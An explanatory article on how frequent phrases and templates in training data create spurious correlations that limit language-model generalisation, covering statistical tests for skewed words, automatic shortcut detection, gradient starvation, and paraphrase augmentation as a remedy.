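# How Frequent Phrases in Training Data Limit Generalisation, and What Paraphrasing the Data Can Repair

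## What it means for a model to depend on wording

A language model learns from text examples, each worded in one way. When a phrase often appears with the same answer, the model can learn to give that answer wherever the phrase appears. It then fails when people ask for the same thing in other words. Developers have met this problem in programs that classify text, in chatbots and in robots that follow written commands. Their usual remedy is paraphrase augmentation, which means rewriting the training examples in several ways and training on the rewrites too.

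A small invented dataset illustrates the problem. An online shop has 800 customer messages, 400 about deliveries and 400 about refunds, and its staff want a model that sorts new messages into these two categories. The phrase "could you please check" appears in 320 of the delivery messages and 80 of the refund messages.

| | Phrase present | Phrase absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 320 | 80 | 400 |
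| Refund | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The rule "phrase present means delivery, phrase absent means refund" correctly labels the 320 delivery messages that contain the phrase and the 320 refund messages that lack it, which is 640 of 800, or 80%. Tossing a coin would get about 50%. But the rule ignores whether a message is about parcels or money, so it mislabels a delivery question when the customer drops the polite opening. It labels "Could you please check where my parcel is?" correctly as a delivery message, but "Where has my parcel got to?" as a refund request.

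The link between the phrase and deliveries is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but is not part of the task. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that such links are called spurious because they tend to change when the data change. A model that relies on one has learned a shortcut.

Neural networks do learn rules this crude. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) compared two similar text classifiers, one of which had a word cue planted in its training data. On a synthetic test set built around the cue, that classifier scored 100% and the other scored at chance. Cues also get into training data by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray, Qi and colleagues examined the training data of Tülu 3, an open language model from the research institute Ai2. The word "elucidate" occurs there about 2,000 times,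 85% of them in a single collection of coding exercises. The finished model sometimes answers with code when a question unrelated to programming uses similarly formal words.

### Training, fine-tuning and testing

A label is the correct answer attached to an example, here "delivery" or "refund". The model learns from a collection of labelled examples called the training set. A program runs these examples through the model, compares each output with its label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The adjustment depends only on how far the output was from the label, so the program treats a correct output the same whether the model relied on a polite phrase or on the request.

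Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of general text, typically by predicting missing or upcoming words, so the text itself supplies the answers. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of data for a particular job, such as the shop's messages. Pretraining helps the model handle varied wording, since a model that has seen millions of English sentences has surely seen many ways of asking about a parcel. But narrow fine-tuning can still tie the model's answers to a few strings of words.

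Developers estimate how a model will do in service by evaluating it on a test set, which consists of examples the model did not train on. They usually make one by shuffling all the available data and holding some of it back. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), who reviewed more than 400 papers in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, note that researchers typically evaluate fine-tuned models on such random splits.

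Suppose the shop collects 200 more messages in the same month from the same sort of customers, half about deliveries and half about refunds. The phrase appears in 80 of the delivery messages and 20 of the refund messages, so the phrase rule is right on 160 of the 200, which is 80% again. The matching scores on old and new messages show that the model has not just memorised the original 800, but a model that understood requests and got a fifth of them wrong would score the same. The rule fails on all 40 messages where the phrase points to the wrong topic and succeeds on all the others. Sorting the test messages within each topic by whether they contain the phrase would expose this, but only someone who already suspected the phrase would think to do so. The problem is harder to detect in a real model, which may combine the phrase with words such as "parcel" and "money", score 95%, and rely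 on the phrase only where the message is unclear.

Some datasets contain no exceptions, so no amount of sorting would help. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. Nothing in the pictures could have shown the network that its designers meant shape, and it learned position. It did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way but dropped to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere.

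Language data have gaps of the same kind. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites a well-known collection of sentence pairs used to test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from the other. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where it does. This is true of both the training set and the test set, so a model that rules out "follows" whenever "cat" appears scores higher on both.

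### Three kinds of failure

The phrase rule can go wrong in three distinct ways, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

The parcel message above is a failure on a rewording, meaning a familiar request in unfamiliar words. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured an extreme case in robot control. OpenVLA is a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. For each set of tasks in LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, its developers fine-tuned it on ten instructions, one fixed string per task, and the benchmark tests it on the same ten strings. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with the original strings and 47.6% with paraphrases. One of the researchers checked 240 paraphrases by hand and judged that 78 changed the task, although they had passed an automatic check. On the paraphrases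 that kept the task, the loss was within the margin of error of the original estimate, so bad rewording does not explain it.

A new subject area causes a different failure. Suppose a pharmacy starts using the shop's model. The labels are still "delivery" and "refund", but the messages are about prescriptions and inhalers. If the two kinds of message are equally frequent there, and "could you please check" is equally common in both, the rule is right half the time. The rule fails even though nobody has reworded the messages, because the correlation came from the habits of the shop's customers, which the pharmacy's customers don't share. Researchers call such messages out-of-domain input, though Hupkes and colleagues point out that "domain" has no precise definition and covers differences of style as well as topic.

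The remaining failure occurs when a familiar phrase has a new meaning. "Could you please check in the shoes I sent back, so that I get my money this week?" contains the phrase word for word, but "check in" here means to register a return. The right label is "refund", but the phrase rule gives "delivery". Hupkes and colleagues mention a clearer example from ordinary language, "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.

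Statisticians would distinguish these cases by two quantities, the probability p(x) of meeting an input x and the probability p(y|x) that y is the right answer to it. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) doesn't, so people send different messages but the right label for each message stays the same. In a label shift, the right answer to the same input changes. Rewordings and the pharmacy's messages are covariate shifts. The message about the shoes is also a covariate shift if x stands for the whole message, because nobody has sent it before. But if x stands only for the presence or absence of the phrase, which is all that the phrase rule uses, the same x now has a different right answer, so a shortcut like this can make an ordinary new message contradict the training data.

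*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports all three failures in one experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on simple facts, and gave each kind of fact its own template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For instance, facts that pair a place with its country had one template, and facts that pair a work with its genre had another. The middle-sized instruction-following model (7 billion parameters) scored 0.92 on the wording it had trained on, 0.75 on a paraphrase, and 0.51 when a fact came in the template of a different subject. When the researchers kept the template but swapped in words of opposite meaning, as in changing "Where is Paris located?" to "Where is Paris undefined?", the model still gave the original answer at a rate of 0.90. This is slightly weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because a person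 might also guess what such a garbled question was meant to ask. With random words in the template, the rate fell to 0.22, so the sentence pattern alone does not explain the high rate.

Tülu 3 is a clearer example of a model responding to a familiar phrase. Its training data contain about 250 questions of the form "When did X invent Y?" in which X did not invent Y, and the model learned to reject the premise. Murray and colleagues found that it then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. It is not known what triggered that reply.

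A robot can fail on a familiar instruction when the scene changes. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the requested object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the six models they tested closed the gripper almost only where the object had stood in training, and the best model reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Wording explains only part of this. In three of the models, including the best, the instruction usually sent the gripper to where the named object used to be. The other three went to the spot they associated with the scene, whatever the instruction was.

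### What rewriting might change

Paraphrase augmentation adds rewordings of training examples to the training data and gives each the label of the original. The shop could reword "Could you please check where my parcel is?" as "Where has my parcel got to?", "My parcel still isn't here, any news?" and "I'd like to know when my parcel will arrive", and label all three "delivery".

*CoTinyVLA* (2026) describes a small robot-control model whose developers turned 40 instructions into 800 by having each one rewritten 20 ways. During training, a random rewrite replaced the original four times out of five. Training without the rewrites lowered the model's score on reworded commands by 12.3 points but did not change its scores under six other kinds of disturbance.

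Paraphrasing the training data can help a model handle reworded text, but it is still unclear why. Most of the research on the subject bears on whether paraphrasing makes the model use meaning or only widens the set of wordings it has memorised.

A model can answer every rewording in a test correctly while still matching strings. *User as Engram* (2026) illustrates this with a method that stores facts about a user by directly editing a small part of a model, without the usual fine-tuning. When each fact was stored under a single phrasing, the model answered half of the reworded questions correctly, mostly those that ended in the same words as the stored phrasing. When each fact was stored under all five test phrasings, the model answered all five correctly. Since none of those phrasings was new to the model, the perfect score is not evidence that it could answer a sixth. The experiment covered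 only four facts.

A test for dependence on wording should use phrasings that did not appear in training. It should also check whether the model uses its instructions at all, because a model that ignores them will perform equally well whatever the wording. Li and colleagues therefore also gave their robots the wrong instruction for the scene, to see how much of each model's success depended on the words. Paraphrasing did not reduce the success of two models stronger than OpenVLA on three of the four sets of tasks. It reduced their success somewhat on the fourth, where all of it depended on the instruction.

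A model that uses meaning must keep its answer when only the wording changes and change it when the request changes. Gardner and colleagues tested the second requirement by having experts make small edits to test examples, most of which changed the correct answer. Scores fell by as much as 25% on the edited examples. They caution that such a test can show that a model fails near a given example but cannot confirm that it has the right rule, because nobody can write out every neighbouring case.

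Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve recent models both by rewording sentences and by changing the situation in which they were said. The test sentences, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them. The models still rejected the sentences when they were reworded. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, which makes the sentence acceptable, the models accepted it far more often, by 53 percentage points on average when they reasoned before answering. Yet their judgements as listeners did not match what they would say as speakers, and their written reasoning suggests that they were recalling a known rule about the puzzle, which philosophers call Moore's paradox. Some of the models named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning. Recalling a rule may fall short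 of reasoning about what the speaker believes, but it is much more than recalling memorised wordings, since the models applied the rule to new phrasings and relaxed it when the situation changed.

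## When a frequent phrase counts as a spurious correlation

The phrases to worry about are both common and much more frequent under one label than another. A phrase can appear in almost every training example and do no harm. Suppose 390 of the shop's 400 delivery messages and 390 of its 400 refund messages begin with "Hello". The greeting is far more common than "could you please check", but it is equally common in both topics, so relying on it doesn't help a model tell them apart. If three customers mention pink wellingtons and all three are asking about deliveries, those words predict the label perfectly, but a rule based on them would classify only three of the 800 messages.

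### A test that combines frequency and skew

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical test that takes both properties into account. For a given word and a given label, it computes

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the data, and p is the share of those occurrences that carry the label. The value p0 is the share expected if the word had no connection with the label, which is 1/2 for two equally common labels and 1/3 for three. The denominator is the standard error, roughly how far p would differ from p0 by chance alone. So z is the difference between p and p0, measured in standard errors.

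The phrase "could you please check" occurs in 400 of the shop's messages, and 320 of these are about deliveries, so p = 0.8, p0 = 0.5 and n = 400. The standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, and z = 0.3/0.025 = 12. Chance almost never produces a skew that large. If the phrase had occurred in only ten messages, eight of them about deliveries, p would still be 0.8, but the standard error would be 0.158 and z about 1.9. A fair coin lands heads at least eight times in ten tosses about 5% of the time, so those ten messages would be weak evidence that the phrase is correlated with deliveries.

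An eight-to-two skew is even weaker evidence when someone tests many words at once. If 28,000 words each occurred ten times and none had any connection with the topic, about 1,500 of them would still lean towards deliveries by eight to two or more. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words tested, a standard precaution called the Bonferroni correction. With 28,000 words, the threshold becomes a z of about 5. A phrase with the shop's 80% skew would need about 70 appearances to reach it.

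The 28,000 words came from SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which "sleeping" and "cat" predict the label. Each pair has one of three labels, depending on whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) gives word counts for SNLI, which people wrote, and for similar data written by language models. Putting the counts for three of these words into the formula, with p0 = 1/3, shows how much frequency affects the result.

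| Word | Writer | Label | p | n | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| least | people | entailment | 0.92 | 78 | 11 |
| Nobody | people | contradiction | 0.93 | 592 | 31 |
| swimming | GPT-4 | contradiction | 0.92 | 16,281 | 159 |

The three words predict their labels about equally well, and z differs only because it grows with the square root of n. Most occurrences of "swimming" come from one stock phrase, "swimming in a pool", which GPT-4 wrote more than 10,000 times.

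Earlier studies ranked words mainly by p, so a word that occurs once goes to the top of the list. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) therefore listed only words that occurred at least five times. The z-test needs no cutoff and also detects slight skews in very common words. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest scores for the neutral label.

To see whether such words affect a model, Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the probability the model gave that label on the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The probability was higher on the high-scoring words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that a single word is a strange input, so the result shows the direction of the model's bias but not how it would treat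 the word in a sentence.

A phrase can have a high z and do little harm. A word that occurs a million times and carries one of two labels 51% of the time has a z of 20, but a model could gain very little by relying on it. Gardner and colleagues model the bias by supposing that a collector starts with balanced examples and discards a fraction r of those that pair the word with the "wrong" label, which gives p = 1/(2 − r). The shop's 0.8 corresponds to r = 0.75, as if 320 refund messages had contained the phrase and three-quarters of them had been discarded. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, since four times as many messages from the same customers would leave p at 0.8 and double z to 24.

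### Whether every such correlation is spurious

The test finds skewed words, but calling the skew spurious requires a further premise. Gardner and colleagues adopt a very strong one, that in any task requiring language understanding, all correlations between single words and labels are spurious. They call a task where this holds a competency problem.

Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually signals praise, but a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically, and a competent reader works out the opinion from how the words combine. On this view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in praise and doesn't show that a model understands reviews. They accept that "amazing" is a useful clue for anyone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. They intend their premise for people who want to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses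 opinions.

They also allow an exception. Their example is the task of deciding whether a phrase belongs with the verb, as in "we ate spaghetti with forks", or with the noun, as in "we ate spaghetti with meatballs". They applied the z-test to pairs of verbs and prepositions and found that "have" followed by "of" almost always has the same label. They do not count this as a flaw in the data, because English grammar very nearly dictates the answer. A skew in the labels is therefore not enough to determine whether a correlation is spurious.

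*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this point with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews because the reviewers like pizza. The z-test treats the two words alike, but other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, while it is hard to imagine any using "amazing" as an insult. Changing "pizza" to "movie" also leaves the review positive, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not.

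Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the premise applies to phrases of any length, not only to single words. They give a tiny training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so every z is 0. A model could still memorise the four pairs, and would then misread "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". If context can overturn the meaning of a word, it can also overturn the meaning of a phrase, so the same reasoning would require balancing pairs of words, then triples, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the data contain nothing to learn.

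Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that a model should learn many of these correlations. People leave most of what they mean unstated, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true, for instance that someone who receives a gift is pleased. A model trained on data in which gifts pleased people exactly half the time would not learn that default. Defaults do cause mistakes. When they gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint, it answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence. They would prefer a model that can abstain or ask when it has too little context. They still think that balancing data removes some harmful correlations, and they would not want a model to use social stereotypes as defaults.

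The objection shows that the premise fails as a general definition, but the premise can still be used to design a hard test of understanding. The objection matters for paraphrase augmentation because a rewrite has to keep the answer the same. A good paraphrase of an enthusiastic review will replace "amazing" with other words of praise, and the model should still associate praise with a good opinion. A workable definition therefore needs to separate words that help determine the answer from words that merely occur alongside it.

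### Irrelevant words and necessary words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make this distinction by asking whether the correct label would change if the text did. They define two probabilities that relate a feature, such as a word, to a label.

The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, the correct label would change if something else that fits the sentence replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with neither would make the label correct. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, and they admit that this covers nearly every word. It is more useful to distinguish irrelevant spurious features, which are neither necessary nor sufficient, from necessary ones, which affect the correct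 label but don't determine it alone.

The polite opener does not change what a customer is asking for. "Could you please check where my parcel is?" is still a delivery question without it, and adding it to a refund request does not make that a delivery question. However, "Could you please check order 4471?" gives no topic, and if unclear messages follow the shop's general pattern, guessing "delivery" is right four times in five. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend this kind of default. It is a sensible guess in the shop but not at the pharmacy, because the phrase never determines what the customer wants.

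The name "Spielberg" in film reviews is a harder case, because the correlation may reflect the fact that many reviewers like his films. Actors' names can also correlate with a review's verdict. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) found a group of names in IMDb film reviews, including James Stewart and Walter Matthau, that occurred in 751 reviews, 88.6% of them positive. Another group, including Steven Seagal and the director Ed Wood, occurred in 174 reviews, 95.5% of them negative. These figures could help predict a film's reception, but they are of little use in judging a particular review, because its verdict normally stays the same if another name replaces the famous one. An exception is when a reviewer uses a famous name as a standard of comparison, as in Joshi and colleagues' example "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where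 a different title could change the verdict.

The word "not" correlates with contradiction partly because the people who wrote the sentence pairs often produced a contradiction by negating the first sentence, and partly because of what the word means. Joshi and colleagues pair "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" with "The differential will not grow", which contradicts it. If an unknown word replaces "not", nobody can tell what the label should be. But "not" doesn't guarantee a contradiction, because many negative sentences agree with each other.

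They estimated the probability of necessity by having a language model fill in replacements for such features and then judging the new labels themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for heavy overlap between the words of the two sentences, and 0 for a double exclamation mark that they had planted in the data. These estimates come from a sample of 20 examples, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact values.

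The two kinds of feature need different tests. To test whether a model relies on an opener or a name, a tester can replace it and check that the answer stays the same. Replacing "not" should change the answer, so the tester instead needs examples that keep the word but have different labels, and the result then also depends on any other differences between those examples. Joshi and colleagues found this problem with word overlap. On pairs that share most of their words but are not entailments, the model RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% when the pairs came from an ordinary test set and 56.2% when they came from a set built around harder grammar, such as passive sentences. The lower score may reflect a weakness with passives as much as a reliance on overlap.

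Removing a necessary feature can also do damage. When the researchers erased information about overlap from a model's internal representation of the text, its accuracy fell sharply on examples where overlap was misleading, but erasing the exclamation marks made little difference. Similarly, a paraphrase can drop "could you please check", but it has to express "not", perhaps as "never" or "fails to".

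The z-test cannot make this distinction, and it can miss necessary words. In Schwartz and Stanovsky's four phrases, "not" has a z of 0, although deleting it from "not good" reverses the label. Eisenstein shows that this can happen whenever negation is equally common under both labels, and concludes that identifying a harmful correlation requires knowledge of the task as well as statistics.

### Finding suspect words automatically

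Nobody can judge every word in a large dataset this way, so researchers have looked for ways to shorten the list of words to check. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) start from a trained model, which narrows the search to correlations that the model has picked up. They describe three steps, which they apply to models that classify reviews as positive or negative.

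The first step ranks words by their influence on the model, using attention scores, which indicate how much weight the model gives each word when it forms its summary of the text. For every occurrence of a word, the method multiplies the attention score by the model's confidence in its answer, with a plus sign for positive answers and a minus sign for negative ones, and then averages the results. Rare words can score highly by accident, so the method subtracts a penalty of λ/log(1 + c), where c is the word's count and λ sets the size of the penalty. Like the n in the z-test, this penalty favours words that occur more often.

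At this stage the list contains both "good" and "Spielberg". The second step runs the same model on reviews of something else, such as restaurants, ranks the words again and keeps only those whose influence has dropped. This removes "good", which matters in both sets of reviews, and keeps "Spielberg". It also wrongly keeps words like "ambitious", which are real praise for a film but seldom appear in restaurant reviews.

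The third step replaces each remaining suspect with similar words, taken from a thesaurus-like database and other sources, and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. A model that has learned what a word means should do about as well with a near-synonym, so the method drops suspects whose replacement makes little difference. In one review of a kitchen product, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the model's answer from negative to positive.

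Wang and colleagues asked three crowd workers whether each word on the resulting lists determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that the workers confirmed as shortcuts.

| Reviews | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen goods | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The kitchen list is mostly brand names and product words, such as "Pyrex" and "utensils", which are easy to recognise as irrelevant. For films, two-thirds of the final list were false alarms, so the method produces candidates for a person to check. The method also needs a second dataset for the same task, and Wang and colleagues warn that attention scores may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

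*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) needs no second dataset, because it compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. A language model represents words as points in a space where related words lie close together. Before fine-tuning on film reviews, the nearest neighbours of "spielberg" included "spiegel" and "goldberg". Afterwards they included "exquisite" and "remarkable", so the model had come to treat the name much like a positive word. The method scores words by this kind of shift, and annotators confirmed 53% of its top 50 words for film reviews as spurious.

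Both methods can classify a word that readers need as a shortcut. The confirmed shortcuts for restaurant reviews in Wang and colleagues' study include "cannot", and those for film reviews in the later study include "not". Annotators understandably decided that neither word makes a review good or bad by itself. But both are necessary words in Joshi and colleagues' sense, so masking them, which is the remedy Wang and colleagues test for listed shortcuts, would remove information needed to understand the review.

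### From words to sentence patterns

A model can also learn a pattern that no single word or phrase reveals. Film reviewers write "3 out of 10", "4/10" and "my grade: d", which have few words in common but all give a rating. Friedman and colleagues detect such patterns by using a program to infer a grammar from the sentences in a dataset, then measuring how much each grammatical structure reveals about the label. One category in their grammar generated all these kinds of rating.

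A simpler approach is to look for templates, the part-of-speech patterns described earlier. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) tag every word in a collection with its part of speech, count all sequences of four to eight tags, and keep the most frequent, typically the top 100. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same template (article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun), although the only word they share is "a".

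As with words, a template that is frequent everywhere is harmless. For their OLMo-2 experiment, Shaib and colleagues count a template as spuriously predictive if it is significantly more frequent in one subject area than in the whole dataset. The z-test makes this comparison in reverse, checking whether a subject area is more common among texts with the template than in the whole dataset. In the shop example, the phrase occurs in 80% of delivery messages and 50% of all messages, while deliveries make up 80% of messages with the phrase and 50% of all messages. Both ratios are 1.6, so the same formula works with a template in place of a word.

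Counting templates can reveal a skew that counting individual phrases misses. Suppose the shop's customers use ten different openers, such as "Would you please confirm" and "Can you please find", and each appears in ten messages, eight of them about deliveries. Each opener has a z of 1.9, well below the threshold of about 5. But all ten share one template (modal verb, pronoun, "please", verb), which occurs 100 times with the same skew and has a z of 6. Replacing "confirm" with "check" would change the phrase but not the template, so this correlation would stay just as strong.

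## Why training favours frequent phrases over meaning

A skewed phrase does harm only if the model comes to rely on it. Training can favour the phrase even when the words about parcels and money in the shop's messages could give the right answer every time. A model with only two features, small enough to work out by hand, shows how this can happen.

### The first training step

The label y is +1 for a delivery message and −1 for a refund message. The phrase feature is +1 if the message contains "could you please check" and −1 if it doesn't. It agrees with the label in 640 of the 800 messages, and the other 160 are exceptions. The meaning feature represents everything in the message that shows what the customer wants. It always has the same sign as the label, but its size is only 0.3 because meaning is harder to extract from text than a fixed string of words.

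The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁ × phrase + w₂ × meaning

A positive score means "delivery" and a negative one means "refund". Both weights start at zero. Training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)), averaged over the messages. It does so by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With a step size of 1, each step adds to each weight the average of

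error × y × feature, where error = 1 / (1 + exp(y × score))

The error is the probability the model gives the wrong label. At the start every score is zero, so every error is 1/2, and the first step sets each weight to half the average of label times feature. For the phrase, label times feature is +1 in 80% of messages and −1 in 20%, so the average is 0.6 and the weight is 0.30. For meaning, label times feature is always 0.3, so the weight is 0.15.

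The phrase now moves the score by 0.30, but meaning moves it by only 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. This difference is larger than the difference between the weights because the meaning feature's small size reduces both its weight and the effect of that weight on the score. The phrase therefore determines the model's answer wherever the two disagree, and the model gets all 160 exceptions wrong. Without the phrase feature, the model would have classified all 800 messages correctly after the same step.

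*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified neural network. Suppose a spurious feature agrees with the label in a share α of the examples. The network at first learns the spurious feature faster than the real one whenever the spurious feature's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the real feature's strength. In the shop's case, the product is 0.6 and the real feature's strength is 0.3. Paraphrasing the messages may change this comparison by lowering α.

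The calculation does not favour the feature that determines the label, and *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same point about updates to pretrained language models.

### Why learning slows once the phrase works

Later steps use the same formula, but the errors are no longer equal. The table shows how much each feature changes the score and how much of the next change in the meaning weight comes from the exceptions.

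| Steps taken | Phrase | Meaning | Messages correct | Share from exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 640 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 640 | 40% |
| 16 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 640 | 50% |
| 42 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 800 | 51% |

By step 16, the error on a typical message has fallen from 0.5 to 0.16, so the 640 messages that fit the phrase rule contribute much less to learning. The error on an exception has risen to 0.66. The exceptions are a fifth of the data but now account for half of the change in the meaning weight, which grows about half as fast as it did at the start. Accuracy stays at 80% for 41 steps, then reaches 100% when meaning outweighs the phrase.

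Even if training continues indefinitely, the model keeps the shortcut, because the phrase weight falls towards log 2 (about 0.69) rather than zero. The model would still label "Could you please check order 4471?" as a delivery.

Researchers call this slowdown gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that frequent features reduce the gradient available for learning rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) defined it formally. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the data and zⱼ* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0, meaning that the network responds less to j when i is stronger. The paper proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength interact during training, although the proof treats the network as linear in its weights.

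They also trained a small network to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. After a slight shift made a straight line possible, it used horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual techniques against overfitting did not change this.

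*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a more extreme case, a path-finding task in which a shortcut takes up so much of the training signal that a language model never learns the task and fails even on ordinary test examples.

### How easily a model can use each feature

The size of 0.3 is invented, but researchers have measured the property it stands for. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) call this property extractability. They train a classifier to detect a feature from the model's representation of the text, then calculate how many bits it would take to transmit the right answers with the classifier's help. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits.

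In their simplest experiment, the inputs were sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the true rule was "contains a 1", which is just as easy to detect, a small network learned it even though counterexamples made up only 0.1% of the training data. When the true rule was "the first number equals the last", which was harder to detect (it took about a thousand times as many bits), the network kept making mistakes even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

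Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of true and spurious features. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that gave nearly perfect results. The easier the true feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. In pairs where the true feature was the easier one, T5 learned it without any counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues caution that they did not show that extractability was the cause. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same preference for easily extracted features when models learn from rewards instead of labels.

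In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data in which the real feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, then made the shortcut 64 times larger in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and this excess was greater in deeper networks.

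Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it. The shop's model is linear, so its recovery at step 42 is probably too optimistic a guide to what a neural network would do.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a nonlinear network trained on labels that depended on whether two inputs were the same or different, which neither input reveals alone. A third input, the shortcut, agreed with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The network learned the shortcut first, and its growing confidence on typical examples then suppressed learning of the real rule. They proved that when exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on typical examples and 0% on exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the shortcut.

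For more common exceptions, the paper gives simulations and an idealised calculation, but not a full proof. In the simulations, the network eventually learned the rule but kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. In the calculation, a network that uses only the shortcut stops learning when its score reaches log((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.2 this is log 4, or about 1.39. The phrase weight in the shop's model would stop at the same value if the meaning weight stayed at zero.

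### Why a few exceptions matter so much

If the phrase agreed with the label in all 800 messages, every message would have the same error at each step, and the meaning weight would always grow 30% as fast as the phrase weight. Meaning would move the score only 9% as much as the phrase, however long the training lasted. The model would therefore always follow the phrase in a new message where the two disagreed.

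*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) tested this on real text. The study used MNLI, which has about 393,000 sentence pairs and the same three labels as SNLI. In MNLI, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually follows from it, but in 727 pairs it does not. The researchers tested fine-tuned models on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose models that rely on word overlap. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists".

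BERT scored 49.9% on HANS without pretraining, which is about chance, and 62.5% with it. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model pretrained on more text, scored 77.1%. Tu and colleagues then removed MNLI training pairs that contradicted the overlap rule, starting with those with the most overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data this way, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop. Pretraining had helped the models learn from the few pairs that contradicted the overlap rule, but it did not give them the right rule when those pairs were missing.

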